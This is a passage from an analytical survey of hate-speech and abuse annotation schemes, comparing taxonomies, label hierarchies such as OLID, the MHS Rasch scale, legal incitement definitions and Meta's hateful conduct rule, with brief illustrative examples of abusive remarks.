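| Class | What it covers | Before | After | Missed |
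|---|---|---|---|---|
| White grievance | Claims that minorities are privileged and the majority is the real victim | 35% | 24% | 30% |
| Incitement to violence | Displays of the in-group's power, and praise for hate groups or their ideas | 28% | 20% | 36% |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | Linking a group to crime or terrorism, or denying historical atrocities | 25% | 18% | 23% |
| Inferiority language | Implying that a group is worth less, including comparisons to animals or disease | 6% | 14% | 12% |
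| Irony | Sarcasm, humour or satire that demeans a group | 3% | 13% | 9% |
| Threats and intimidation | Commitment to harming a group or removing its rights | 1% | 10% | 6% |

Some categories include content that a reader might not expect from their names. "Incitement to violence" includes praise of Nazism that doesn't call for any action, which would count as support for a hateful entity in Dynamic. Threats include a demand to end all immigration by non-white people, although it doesn't mention violence. "White grievance" describes a complaint typical of one majority in one country, so a researcher in India or Nigeria would have to rewrite the category.

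The classes also overlap, as ElSherief and colleagues acknowledge. One of their examples of irony, "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans", also presents Americans as victims of unfair treatment, which is close to grievance. A single tweet could easily combine irony, grievance and threat, because irony is a manner of speaking, grievance is a complaint and a threat is an act.

Before the dataset was enlarged, the six classes covered 98.6% of the implicit tweets, and the assistants chose "other" for only 58. The classes therefore cover American hate groups in those years well, but they might not suit ordinary users, who may express prejudice without any ideology.

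The best classifier, which used the language model BERT, reached an F1 of 0.70 when separating implicit hate from non-hate and a macro-F1 of 0.59 on the six classes. Perspective, Google's ready-made toxicity tool, scored an F1 of 0.55 on the simpler two-class task. These results are from 2021, and later language models are much better at drawing inferences.

The classifier did best on inferiority, irony and threats, the three classes that the team had enlarged. The low miss rates for these classes may therefore have more to do with how the team found the examples than with the kind of attack. ElSherief and colleagues warned that examples found by a classifier may be easier to classify than others, and that posts from older datasets may contain accidental clues to their labels.

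The team also examined 100 hateful tweets that the classifier had missed. Some contained coded symbols, such as the triple brackets that antisemites put around names. Others combined two statements that are harmless on their own, as in "I like him and he's white". A label such as "implicit" doesn't record what the reader is meant to infer, so two annotators also wrote out the target and the implied claim of each tweet in plain words.

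### Two wider taxonomies

Banko, MacKeen and Ray (2020), in *A Unified Typology of Harmful Content*, started from the rules that platforms enforce. They drew on the policies of six large platforms, a United Nations treaty, and advice from health and civil society organisations. Their 13 types fall into four groups:

- Hate and harassment: doxing (publishing someone's private details), identity attack, identity misrepresentation, insult, sexual aggression and threat of violence.
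- Self-inflicted harm: promotion of eating disorders, and self-harm.
- Ideological harm: extremism, terrorism and organised crime as one type, and misinformation as another.
- Exploitation: adult sexual services, child sexual abuse material and scams.

Banko and colleagues wanted moderators to be able to act on the labels, so they separated behaviour that calls for different responses and avoided defining types by words such as "hateful" or "toxic", which annotators interpret differently. The types can overlap. A threat to shoot up a school is a threat of violence, and is also an identity attack if it singles out an ethnic group.

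One taxonomy splits abuse of identity groups by severity. It classes slurs, dehumanisation, calls for exclusion and claims of low intelligence as identity attacks. Milder stereotypes, such as remarks about a group's spending habits or unappetising food, are classed as identity misrepresentation. It also lists conditions that make other types of abuse severe, including immediate danger, lasting harm, a vulnerable target or a breach of privacy. It treats severity as a category, whereas some researchers measure it on a continuous scale.

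Banko and colleagues assume that the target of an insult is taking part in the conversation, and they exclude insults to celebrities and other absent people. Under their rule, "The mayor is a fool" counts as an insult only if the mayor is in the discussion. CAD counts the remark as personal abuse in both cases, but labels abuse "to" a person separately from abuse "about" a person. A moderator using CAD would therefore flag insults to absent people that a moderator using Banko and colleagues' scheme would ignore.

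In *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning*, Hosseini Moghaddam, Lyons and colleagues (2025) built their taxonomy from datasets instead of policies. They went through 18 English datasets one at a time, starting with the newest, and either matched each of the 119 labels to their taxonomy or changed the taxonomy to fit it. The final taxonomy has five categories and 17 dimensions. Each dimension is a separate question for the annotator, so a post gets a combination of labels instead of one label from a single list.

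Take the invented reply "It must be hard to follow a recipe at your age." The main dimensions would describe it roughly as follows:

| Dimension | Options | This reply |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Original post, or reaction to an abusive, non-abusive or counter-hate post | Reaction |
| Target | Individual (the author of the earlier post, or someone else) or group | The author |
| Intensity | Threat of physical violence (threatening, glorification) or verbal abuse (dehumanisation, derogation, animosity) | Derogation |
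| Directness | Explicit or implicit | Implicit |
| Theme | Twelve, including religion, gender, race, age, appearance and politics | Age |

Banko and colleagues would probably call this reply identity misrepresentation, a type that includes subtle expressions of bias. They build the target and severity of abuse into the definitions of their types. The later taxonomy adds context and directness, and it labels theme separately, so a researcher can pick out, for example, all the abuse about age. It is also narrower, covering only abuse of people and excluding scams, self-harm and general misinformation.

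With directness as a separate dimension, the veiled threat to the hostel can now be labelled both threatening and implicit. But the change gives "animosity" a new meaning. In Dynamic and CAD the word refers to implicit abuse, while Hosseini Moghaddam and colleagues use it for hostile accusations and blame, which may be open, and put stereotypes under derogation. Merging the datasets by label name would mix subtle remarks with open accusations.

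Another problem is that each text can have only one intensity, even if it fits more than one. For example, "Immigrants are leeches, so let's run them out of town" both dehumanises and threatens.

Hosseini Moghaddam and colleagues measured how well their taxonomy fitted the labels in 18 datasets. Its completeness, the share of labels that match at least one class, was 0.99. Its soundness, the share of classes that match at least one label, was 0.96. These scores are high partly because the researchers built the taxonomy from the same datasets. The scores don't show whether the taxonomy would fit a new dataset or whether annotators could apply it consistently, and the team left tests with users for later work.

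Hosseini Moghaddam and colleagues found a category for all but two labels. Both came from CounterHate, a dataset of replies to tweets that opposed hate, and marked replies that agreed with those tweets. They couldn't place these two because some text that opposes hate is itself abusive.

### Counterspeech

CAD has one of the more developed treatments of counterspeech. Vidgen, Nguyen and their team labelled about 25,000 Reddit posts and comments using six main categories. Three cover abuse directed at an identity, an affiliation (such as a political party or a profession) or a person. The non-abusive categories are counterspeech, non-hateful slurs and neutral content.

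In CAD, a comment is counterspeech only if it responds to actual abuse, so annotators read each conversation from the beginning. This rule excludes some posts that condemn hate. For example, "A man on the bus called my neighbour a [slur]. Nobody should have to put up with that" is not counterspeech if it opens a discussion, because it responds to no earlier comment. Annotators would probably label it a non-hateful use of a slur.

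Counterspeech was rare (220 of the 27,494 labels) and hard to identify. Two annotators first labelled each entry independently, and their kappa for counterspeech was 0.27, the lowest of the six categories. They had little practice with it and sometimes couldn't tell whether a comment opposed the abuse or quietly supported it. An annotator who overlooked the original abuse would also miss every reply that challenged it. The annotators then settled their disagreements in discussions led by an expert, so the final labels should be better than the initial ones. The best classifier reached an F1 of only 0.09 on counterspeech, but it was given each comment without the conversation needed to apply the definition.

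CAD and the taxonomy of Hosseini Moghaddam and colleagues classify abusive counterspeech in opposite ways. The table applies both sets of definitions to three hypothetical replies to the comment "Immigrants are idiots".

| Reply | CAD | Hosseini Moghaddam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| "That's untrue and unkind." | Counterspeech: non-abusive | Supportive: non-abusive |
| "Only a brainless fool would write that." | Counterspeech: non-abusive | Abusive, aimed at the author |
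| "Leave them alone. Typical stupid Welshman." | Counterspeech: non-abusive | Abusive, with national origin as its theme |

Hosseini Moghaddam and colleagues count any harmful language as abusive, whatever its purpose. In an argument about a war, for example, they would give hateful posts from either side the same label, even if one side was answering the other. They acknowledge that this departs from CAD.

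The contrast is less stark in practice than in the table, because CAD allows several main categories for one comment. An annotator could label the last reply as both counterspeech and identity-directed abuse. About 10% of the training entries that weren't neutral had more than one main category. A researcher who uses CAD therefore has to check all of a comment's labels. Assuming that all counterspeech is harmless could train a classifier to miss identity-directed abuse, such as the insult to the Welsh in that reply.

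Counterspeech is often rude, at least in some settings. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) found high toxicity scores in counterspeech replies and checked whether quoted hate was responsible. The researchers deleted block quotes and replaced common slurs with the word "person", but the scores hardly changed. This check would have missed hateful phrases repeated without quotation marks, but it still suggests that much of the hostility came from the repliers themselves. How a taxonomy treats abusive counterspeech could therefore affect a large share of counterspeech replies.

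### Quotation and slurs

A classifier can also label a polite reply as hateful if the writer repeats words to object to them. Philosophers distinguish between using a phrase, as in "Immigrants are idiots", and mentioning it, as in the reply "It's cruel to say that immigrants are idiots".

In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether models mistake counterspeech for hate, using hateful statements and replies written by experts. GPT-4, then one of the strongest language models, wrongly labelled 9% of the replies as hate, and several older classifiers wrongly labelled about 20% or more. The researchers also asked the models whether each text used or mentioned the harmful words. Across replies to hate and misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16% of those where it answered this question incorrectly and 5% of those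 where it answered correctly. Instructions that explained the distinction reduced the errors. Because experts wrote the replies to hate, the test probably contained few of the insults found in ordinary counterspeech.

Guidelines differ on when a quotation is harmless. Caselli and colleagues treat a tweet as not abusive if its only abuse is in a quotation and nothing suggests that the writer agrees with it. This rule protects people who report what they have heard, but it could also protect someone who posts a hateful slogan in quotation marks without comment. Banko and colleagues exempt accounts of what people outside the conversation have said. Read literally, this exemption doesn't cover a reply that quotes the comment it answers, though their exemption for discussing slurs and hate speech might. Dynamic's annotators wrote counterspeech, including versions from members of the attacked group,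 to expose a classifier to hateful phrases in harmless texts.

Whether a slur counts as abuse may depend on who is speaking. Banko and colleagues exempt slurs that members of a group use among themselves. An annotator who knows nothing about the writer can't apply this rule with much confidence.

CAD's category of non-hateful slurs covers reclaimed words and slurs used to comment on prejudice or oppose it. Hateful uses count as identity-directed abuse. Annotators agreed more on non-hateful slurs than on any other category, with a kappa of 0.75, perhaps because slurs are easy to spot. However, they found only 149 examples, and Vidgen and colleagues left the category out of their classification tests. They relabelled entries that had no other label as "neutral", so the tests can't show whether the classifiers recognised a slur as non-hateful.

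Caselli and colleagues had no separate label for such cases. In one tweet, a user told another "I miss you" and added a sexist insult. The team couldn't see the conversation, so they couldn't tell whether the tweet was affectionate or threatening, and they labelled it not abusive. In CAD, annotators use the label for a non-hateful slur when they judge that the use was harmless. A researcher who combined the two datasets would be treating tweets that lacked the context to be judged as if they had been judged harmless.

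## How the labels are arranged: lists, hierarchies and scales

Annotators can record a mixed or doubtful case only if the label scheme allows it. In CAD, they could label a comment as both counterspeech and identity-directed abuse. Waseem and Hovy gave each tweet a single label, so no tweet could be labelled both racist and sexist. Two teams using the same definition can therefore record very different amounts of what their annotators noticed.

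### Five arrangements

Wang and colleagues sorted most of the 135 datasets in their survey into five types of label arrangement. The table applies each type to an invented post: "Old women shouldn't be allowed to drive. Hopeless, every one of them."

| Arrangement | Datasets | Possible label for the post | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 34 | Hateful | Whom the post attacks, and how |
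| One of several classes | 24 | Sexism | The attack on older people |
| Several labels at once | 4 | Sexism, ageism | Whether the writer means older women in particular |
| Hierarchy | 54 | Hateful, then aimed at a group, then women | The attack on age, if annotators can follow only one branch |
| Parallel dimensions | 7 | Target: women, older people. Conduct: insult, exclusion. Directness: explicit | Which attack goes with which target, if a post has several of each |

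These counts cover 123 datasets. Some teams label individual words instead, which shows where the abuse is, but annotators then have to agree on where it begins and ends.

A list of classes works well if they are mutually exclusive, but targeted groups often overlap. Wang and colleagues warn that a classifier trained on single labels may be biased, because people who belong to several groups are systematically underrepresented. In other lists, the classes are levels of severity. Hosseini Moghaddam and colleagues describe a dataset by Toraman and colleagues (2022) in which threats and incitement to violence are "hate speech", while humiliation, discrimination and insults are "offensive language". Standard classifier scoring does not account for this order, so labelling a threat "normal" counts as no worse an error than labelling it "offensive".

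Letting annotators choose several labels accommodates posts that fit more than one category, but the labels have no stated relation to each other. Unless the guidelines forbid it, an annotator could tick "threat" without ticking "abusive". In a hierarchy, a threat is abusive by definition, because annotators only reach the question about threats after deciding that the post is abusive.

Each branch of a hierarchy can also have its own criteria for subdivision. CAD divides abuse of identity groups by the kind of attack, but divides personal abuse only by whether the writer is speaking to the victim or about them. It therefore labels a threat against immigrants as a threat, but a threat against an individual only as personal abuse.

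Of the 54 hierarchies, 43 start with a yes-or-no question. Another 34 datasets have only a yes-or-no label, so the labelling in 77 of the 135 datasets (57%) depends on one initial yes-or-no decision.

Parallel dimensions avoid this dependence. *Multilingual and Multi-Aspect Hate Speech Analysis* has separate labels for directness, type of hostility, the characteristic attacked, the group and the sentiment. "None" is one of the options for hostility, so an annotator can record a target without first deciding that the post is hostile. Hosseini Moghaddam and colleagues say that researchers can extend such a taxonomy without rebuilding it.

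The drawback is that annotators have more questions to answer, and few posts share the same combination of answers. Five kinds of attack, two degrees of directness and eight targets make 80 combinations. A dataset with 5,000 abusive posts would average about 62 posts per combination, and many combinations would have almost none.

### OLID: offensive, targeted, and at whom

Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*, introduced one of the most reused hierarchies, the Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID). It contains 14,100 English tweets, which Caselli and colleagues later relabelled. The labels have three levels:

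- Level A: Is the tweet offensive? Insults, threats and any swearing count, and an insult can be veiled.
- Level B: If it is offensive, does it insult or threaten someone or something, or is it untargeted swearing?
- Level C: If it has a target, is that an individual, a group, or something else, such as an organisation or an event?

"What a bloody awful Monday" is offensive but untargeted, so it has no label at level C. "Martin, you're a selfish fool" is offensive, targeted and aimed at an individual.

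| Level | Label | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| A | Not offensive | 9,460 |
| A | Offensive | 4,640 |
| B | Targeted | 4,089 |
| B | Untargeted | 551 |
| C | Individual | 2,507 |
| C | Group | 1,152 |
| C | Other | 430 |

Two paid online workers labelled each tweet at every level. They agreed at all levels on about 60% of the tweets. For the rest, Zampieri and colleagues added a third worker and took the majority vote. They report a kappa of 0.83 for level A, but this comes from only 21 tweets in a trial.

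The hierarchy has no label for hate speech, although some researchers use "group" as a substitute. Zampieri and colleagues wrote that many of the insults to groups correspond to what people usually understand as hate speech. *SOLID* (2020), which describes a larger dataset with the same three levels, defines the group label as hate speech. This substitution is risky because OLID's groups include political ones, and half of its tweets came from searches for political terms such as "liberals" and "gun control". Someone who selected the group tweets would collect a good deal of political abuse and miss attacks on one person for belonging to an ethnic or religious group, since those tweets have the label "individual".

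Other researchers soon adopted the scheme. *SemEval-2019 Task 6* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition that treated each level as a separate task and drew entries from 115 teams. *SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020) used all three levels for English but only level A for Arabic, Danish, Greek and Turkish. *Offensive Language Detection on Social Media Using XLNet* (2025) uses OLID, partly because of its hierarchy.

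### How an error at the first level spreads

Under OLID's rules, the earlier example of implicit abuse, "Funny how the bikes started vanishing when the new families moved in," should probably be labelled offensive, targeted and group. But if two of three annotators see nothing wrong with the post, its gold label is "not offensive" and the third annotator's answers about the target are lost. A count of insults to groups based on OLID's labels would then omit the post.

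Classifiers that work through the levels in order have the same problem. Zampieri and colleagues' best classifier for level A found 63% of the offensive test tweets. At level B, their best classifier recognised 90% of the targeted tweets as targeted, and at level C it recognised 60% of the insults to groups. But they tested the levels separately, giving the classifiers for levels B and C only tweets whose gold labels qualified. The test set contains 78 insults to groups. If these were missed at the same rates as other tweets, running the three classifiers in sequence would give the right final label to about

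78 × 0.63 × 0.90 × 0.60 ≈ 27 tweets

This is 34% of the insults to groups, compared with 60% in the separate test of level C. More than half of the losses occur at level A. The real figure would be lower if insults to groups tend to be more veiled than other offensive tweets.

The level A classifier also wrongly flagged about 7% of the 620 harmless test tweets, or 43. If the classifiers were run in sequence, these tweets would go on to level B, which could not correct the mistake because its only options are "targeted" and "untargeted".

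### Eleven kinds of sexism

*SemEval-2023 Task 10* (Kirk, Yin and colleagues, 2023) uses a hierarchy of labels to make moderation easier to explain. If a comment is labelled only "sexist", a user may not understand why, and a moderator can't easily check the decision. The dataset contains 20,000 comments, half from Reddit and half from Gab. Three trained annotators, from a pool of 19 who all identified as women, labelled each comment, and experts settled disagreements.

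At the first level, 4,854 comments (24%) were sexist, meaning that they abused women because of their gender, alone or in combination with another identity. The annotators divided these into four categories and then 11 finer classes:

| Category | Comments | Finer classes |
|---|---|---|
| Threats, plans to harm and incitement | 443 | Threats (80); incitement and encouragement (363) |
| Derogation | 2,271 | Descriptive attacks (1,024); aggressive and emotive attacks (961); dehumanising attacks and sexual objectification (286) |
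| Animosity | 1,665 | Casual use of gendered slurs and insults (910); stereotypes and supposedly fixed differences between the sexes (596); backhanded compliments (91); condescending explanations or unwelcome advice (68) |
| Prejudiced discussion | 475 | Support for the mistreatment of individual women (107); support for systemic discrimination (368) |

The invented comment "Lovely parking, for a woman" is sexist because it belittles women's driving. It belongs under animosity because the insult is implied, and within animosity it counts as a backhanded compliment.

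Kirk and colleagues wanted the finer classes to be mutually exclusive, but some comments fit more than one. "Women are hopeless drivers, so they shouldn't have licences" contains a descriptive attack and also supports discrimination, and an annotator has to choose one class.

The "not sexist" label also covers comments that abuse other groups. Annotators could flag such abuse, and a majority did so for 2,098 of the 15,146 comments with this label, or about 14%. A researcher who treated every "not sexist" comment as harmless would be wrong about at least these 2,098.

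### How scores fell from level to level

The next table gives the best macro-F1 at each level of the two hierarchies and, for comparison, the score from always choosing the most common class.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLID (2019): number of classes | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| OLID: best score | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| OLID: always the most common class | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Sexism (2023): number of classes | 2 | 4 | 11 |
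| Sexism: best score | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Sexism: always the most common class | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

These results come from older systems, so they are weak evidence of what current language models can do. They also don't show that finer distinctions are always harder. OLID's best classifier at level C had an F1 of 0.67 for groups and 0.75 for individuals, which average 0.71, slightly above the score for level B. Its macro-F1 across all three classes was only 0.47 because its F1 for "other" was zero. That class mixed organisations, events and issues, and had only 395 training tweets.

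In the sexism competition, scores fell partly because of the number of classes, since choosing among 11 is harder than choosing between two. The smallest class also had only 47 training comments. Kirk and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the confusion comes from the imbalance in class sizes and how much from the categories themselves.

Some of the errors do suggest a problem with the categories. Systems often confused descriptive attacks with stereotypes, both of which make claims about what women are like. They also often confused aggressive attacks with the casual use of slurs, which involves similar words. In each pair, one class is under derogation and the other under animosity. As in Dynamic, these two categories differ mainly in how openly the writer attacks, so comments with similar content end up on different branches. If openness and content were labelled separately, a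 system could get one right and the other wrong.

Systems made errors at the first level here too. The ten best systems all misclassified the same 162 of the 4,000 test comments, and about 100 of these were sexist comments labelled as not sexist. Of those 100, 41% were animosity and 9% were threats. Kirk and colleagues think this is because animosity is often implicit and threats are usually explicit.

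But animosity is also a much larger category than threats. The comments that all ten systems missed made up 17% of the prejudiced discussion in the test set, 12% of the animosity, 10% of the threats and 7% of the derogation. Threats were not especially easy by this measure, although nine missed threats are too few to support a firm conclusion. A moderator who relied on these systems would underestimate prejudiced discussion the most. Some of the apparent errors may have been correct, since two of the researchers reread 100 of the 162 comments and decided that the annotators had mislabelled 24 of them.

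### The MHS scale

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, argue that hatefulness is a matter of degree. They compare a yes-or-no label to a weather forecast limited to "hot" or "cold". Their dataset, MHS, gives each comment a score on a continuous scale. They first described eight levels for the scale to cover, from supportive speech and counterspeech, through neutral speech, to bias, hostility, dehumanisation, violence and genocide.

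Annotators answered ten questions, called items, about each comment, and a statistical model combined their answers to place the comment on this scale. Most items had five possible answers, for example from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". An item's difficulty in the table is an estimate of how hateful a comment has to be before annotators tend to choose the answers that indicate more hate.

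| Item | What annotators judged | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | How negative or positive the comment is | −2.62 |
| Respect | Whether it is respectful towards the group | −2.26 |
| Attack or defend | Whether it attacks or defends the group | −1.10 |
| Insult | Whether it insults the group | −0.94 |
| Status | Whether it presents the group as inferior or superior | −0.51 |
| Dehumanise | Whether it dehumanises the group, for example by comparing it to an animal | 0.61 |
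| Humiliate | Whether it humiliates the group | 0.63 |
| Hate speech | Whether it meets a definition of hate speech (yes, no or unclear) | 0.86 |
| Violence | Whether it calls for violence against the group | 2.22 |
| Genocide | Whether it calls for the deliberate killing of a large number of the group | 3.11 |

The order is roughly what Kennedy and colleagues had expected. Many comments are negative about a group, and few call for killing its members.

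The questionnaire still includes a yes-or-no question. After the item on sentiment, annotators said whether the comment was about a person or group with a listed characteristic, such as religion or age. If they said no, they skipped the items about the group, so an annotator who missed a coded reference to immigrants would record much less about the comment, as in OLID.

The model comes from Rasch measurement, a method developed for tests. The comments are like exam candidates, the items are the questions and the annotators are the examiners. The formula compares the probability of one answer with the probability of the next lower one:

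log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ

- pₖ is the probability that annotator j gives comment n the answer k on item i. Higher answers are more hateful.
- pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next lower answer.
- θₙ is the hatefulness of the comment, which becomes its score.
- δᵢ is the difficulty of the item.
- αⱼ is the severity of the annotator. As with a strict examiner who rarely gives high marks, a severe annotator needs more evidence before choosing a hateful answer.
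- τₖ is the step term, the extra difficulty of moving from answer k−1 to answer k.

Suppose a comment has a hatefulness of 1.2 and an annotator is deciding whether it humiliates a group, an item with a difficulty of 0.63. The annotator's severity is 0.5 and the step from "neutral" to "agree" has a value of 0.3 (both invented). The log-odds are

1.2 − 0.63 − 0.5 − 0.3 = −0.23

The odds are e^−0.23, or about 0.79, so "agree" is 0.79 times as likely as "neutral". For a more lenient annotator with a severity of −0.5, the log-odds rise to 0.77 and the odds to about 2.2. The two annotators may well answer differently even though the comment's hatefulness is the same.

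To estimate an annotator's severity, the researchers need other annotators to label some of the same comments. Each annotator labelled 26 comments, six of them from a small reference set that many others also labelled. If one annotator consistently gives lower answers than others do for the same comments, the model attributes the difference to that annotator's severity and adjusts the scores.

*The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) reports low agreement on every item, with a Krippendorff's alpha below 0.5, which would normally count against a dataset. Kennedy and colleagues argue that strict and lenient annotators can be expected to disagree, so the important question is whether each annotator is consistent. They removed almost a third of the 11,143 annotators, for reasons such as erratic answers or working too fast.

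A single number can't describe an annotator who is strict about some targets and lenient about others, which weakens this reply. Sachdeva and colleagues cite evidence from MHS that annotators were more likely to find elements of hate in comments about groups they belonged to. Researchers can extend the model to test for such patterns, but the basic formula averages over them.

Annotators also struggled with the five-point answers. Sachdeva and colleagues merged answers to improve the model's fit, which left five of the ten items (status, dehumanise, violence, genocide and hate speech) with only two possible answers. Much of the scale is therefore still built from yes-or-no judgements, though it combines several instead of using just one.

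A revised version of *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) reports a reliability of 94%, enough to distinguish five or six bands of hatefulness, fewer than the eight levels the researchers had described. In the original analysis, comments chosen to illustrate hostility had similar average scores to those chosen to illustrate dehumanisation, and the same was true of violence and genocide.

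Like Hada and colleagues' scale of offensiveness, the MHS scale can't separate tone from prejudice. Annotators who took "Women need to be protected" as a compliment would rate it as positive and respectful, so the comment's score could be close to that of supportive speech. Angry counterspeech could score as more hateful than it is because annotators would rate it as negative and disrespectful.

Kennedy and colleagues intended the scale to keep its meaning when other people used it. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, tested this with nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. A scale built only from the models' answers ranked comments much as the human scale did, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But the spacing between the most severe items changed. Relative to the milder items, the models needed a more hateful comment than people did before they reported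 dehumanisation, violence or genocide.

### Cutting the scale back to yes or no

Hugging Face's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech* suggests that scores above 0.5 are roughly hate speech, those from −1 to 0.5 are neutral or ambiguous, and those below −1 are counterspeech or supportive speech. The next table applies these cut-offs to the example that Kennedy and colleagues give for each level.

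| Level of the example | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|
| Genocide | 2.69 | Hate speech |
| Violence | 2.55 | Hate speech |
| Dehumanisation | 1.51 | Hate speech |
| Hostility | 1.18 | Hate speech |
| Bias | 0.90 | Hate speech |
| Neutral | −0.50 | Neutral or ambiguous |
| Counterspeech | −0.82 | Neutral or ambiguous |
| Supportive | −2.99 | Counterspeech or supportive |

A yes-or-no scheme gives the first five examples the same label, although one expresses a prejudice and another calls for killing. It also gives opposite labels to two comments with scores of 0.4 and 0.6. There may be many such pairs, because the cut-off is close to the average score. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) reports a mean of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 2.31 for the part of MHS it analyses.

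Kennedy and colleagues also compared the score with annotators' agreement on the hate speech item. The correlation was 0.60, so the item explained 36% of the variation in the score, and they concluded that the score contains about three times as much information as the item. This probably exaggerates the score's advantage for someone who only wants to find hate, because part of the scale runs from neutral to supportive speech, where most annotators would answer "no" every time.

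Answers to a single yes-or-no question can also be unrepresentative of how models and people differ in general. The nine language models in Sachdeva and Boudol's study found hate more readily than the median human annotator overall, and the difference was larger than expected on the hate speech item. Comparing them on this item alone would overestimate the general difference.

Moderators still need a cut-off to decide whether to remove a comment, but a continuous score such as Hada and colleagues' lets them choose it and set a lower one for warnings. When annotators give only yes-or-no answers, each has already applied their own cut-off. Paschalides and colleagues point out that a classifier choosing between "hate" and "not hate" also applies a cut-off, normally 0.5 on its score, so an apparent improvement may come only from a shift in that cut-off.

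Researchers who use MHS sometimes don't use its continuous score. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) instead uses the answers to the hate speech item for 3,000 comments, each with one to five votes. The vote was tied on 379 comments (13%). The continuous score would have given each of these comments a position on the scale, adjusted for the severity of the annotators who voted.

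## The categories used in law, on platforms and in AI moderation tools

Prosecutors, moderators and automatic filters need categories with a threshold because they have to decide whether to act, whereas researchers can score a comment for hatefulness and leave the cut-off to someone else. A court can convict the writer, a platform can remove the post, and a filter can block a chatbot's reply before anyone reads it. Dataset makers borrow categories from law, platforms and filters, often without the conditions attached to them.

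### Incitement in law

The main international rule is Article 20(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty. The European Union's 2008 Framework Decision requires member states to make certain speech a crime. The table compares both rules with United States law.

| | Conduct | Groups | Intent | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant, Article 20(2) | Advocating hatred in a way that incites discrimination, hostility or violence | National, racial, religious | Implied by "advocacy" | Not stated |
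| EU Framework Decision | Inciting violence or hatred | Race, colour, religion, descent, national or ethnic origin | Required | Required |
| United States | No offence of hate speech as such; threats and incitement to imminent lawless action are crimes | None: the target's identity is irrelevant | Required for incitement; recklessness is enough for threats | Not required |

Under the Covenant, states must prohibit such advocacy by law but don't have to make it a crime. Experts convened by the UN human rights office adopted the Rabat Plan of Action in 2012. It reserves criminal penalties for the most serious cases, and its threshold test has six factors: the social and political context, the speaker's standing, the intent, the content and form of the speech, its reach, and how likely it is to cause harm. An annotator who sees only the text can judge the content and form and perhaps guess the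 intent, but usually knows little about the other four.

The Framework Decision sets a minimum. Dutch law, which Khurana and colleagues turned into questions for annotators, goes further by covering disability and homosexuality. German law protects "sections of the population", which can include refugees. Member states can also narrow the offence by requiring that the speech be threatening, abusive or insulting, or disturb public order.

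The United States accepted the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights on condition that Article 20 would not require it to restrict speech that its constitution protects. American platforms therefore write their own rules on hate. Schaffner and Bhagoji (2024) contrast this with copyright, where US law is well established.

European institutions also use wider definitions outside criminal law. A 2022 Council of Europe recommendation, quoted by Alkiviadou for the think tank The Future of Free Speech, includes speech that merely denigrates people. It lists age, disability, sex, gender identity and sexual orientation among the characteristics it covers. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates platforms, refers to illegal hate speech without defining it. A dataset described as following "the European definition" could therefore cover very different posts depending on which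 definition was used.

### Turning the EU rule into questions

Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues (2020), in *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, broke the Framework Decision's main offence into questions that people without legal training could answer:

1. Does the post refer to a group of people, or to an individual as a member of one?
2. Is the group distinguished by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin?
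3. Does the post incite hatred or violence against the group?

A post is punishable if all three answers are yes. For "refugees" and "foreigners", the answer to the second question is no because they are too general to identify a nationality or ethnic group. The Framework Decision doesn't define incitement, so the researchers used German case law, which requires that the writer intend to influence others and not just express contempt.

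The first test of the questions used 156 posts in German, which had to be invented because the public prosecutors who supplied the reference verdicts must open an investigation into any punishable post they see. The prosecutors agreed closely with one another. Laypeople who had only the text of the German law agreed very little, and those who answered the questions did better.

Two laypeople then labelled a dataset of 1,000 posts, and a lawyer labelled 101 of them. Pairs of annotators reached kappas of 0.52 to 0.70 on whether a post had a protected target and whether it contained incitement, but only 0.33 to 0.43 on whether it was punishable. Agreement was weak on inciting hatred, with kappas of 0 to 0.39, compared with 0.56 to 0.74 for inciting violence. Zufall and colleagues conclude that laypeople can annotate reliably, but their figures support this better for the questions about target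 and incitement than for whether a post is punishable. Only about 40 of the posts were punishable, so the kappas for that judgement are also imprecise.

Of the 425 tweets in the dataset that the GermEval 2019 competition had labelled as abuse or insults, less than 1% (about four) were punishable. A classifier trained on ordinary abuse labels would therefore be nearly useless for finding crimes. Foreigners and migrants were the most frequent targets, with 155 mentions, although the Framework Decision doesn't explicitly protect them.

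Training a classifier directly on the verdicts gave an F1 of 0.39 for punishable posts. Combining separate classifiers for the questions gave 0.42, too small a difference to matter with so few examples. But the second method lets a prosecutor see which condition the system marked as met.

### Meta's rule on hateful conduct

Meta's *Hateful Conduct* rule applies to Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It prohibits direct attacks on people, rather than on concepts or institutions, based on ten protected characteristics. The rule divides attacks into two tiers by severity. Tier 1 includes comparisons to animals, accusations of violent or sexual crime, slurs, and stereotypes with a history of intimidation or violence. Tier 2 includes insults, cursing and calls for exclusion.

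Some groups are only partially protected. Age counts only alongside another protected characteristic, so the earlier post about pensioners' driving doesn't break the rule, but the same remark about old women probably does. Migrants and refugees are protected only from Tier 1 attacks. The rule exempts satire, condemnation of hate, attacks on less than half of a group, and some cursing at a gender after a romantic break-up.

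Meta rewrote the rule in January 2025 and renamed it from "hate speech" to "hateful conduct". The table gives some of the changes.

| Content | Earlier rule | Since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
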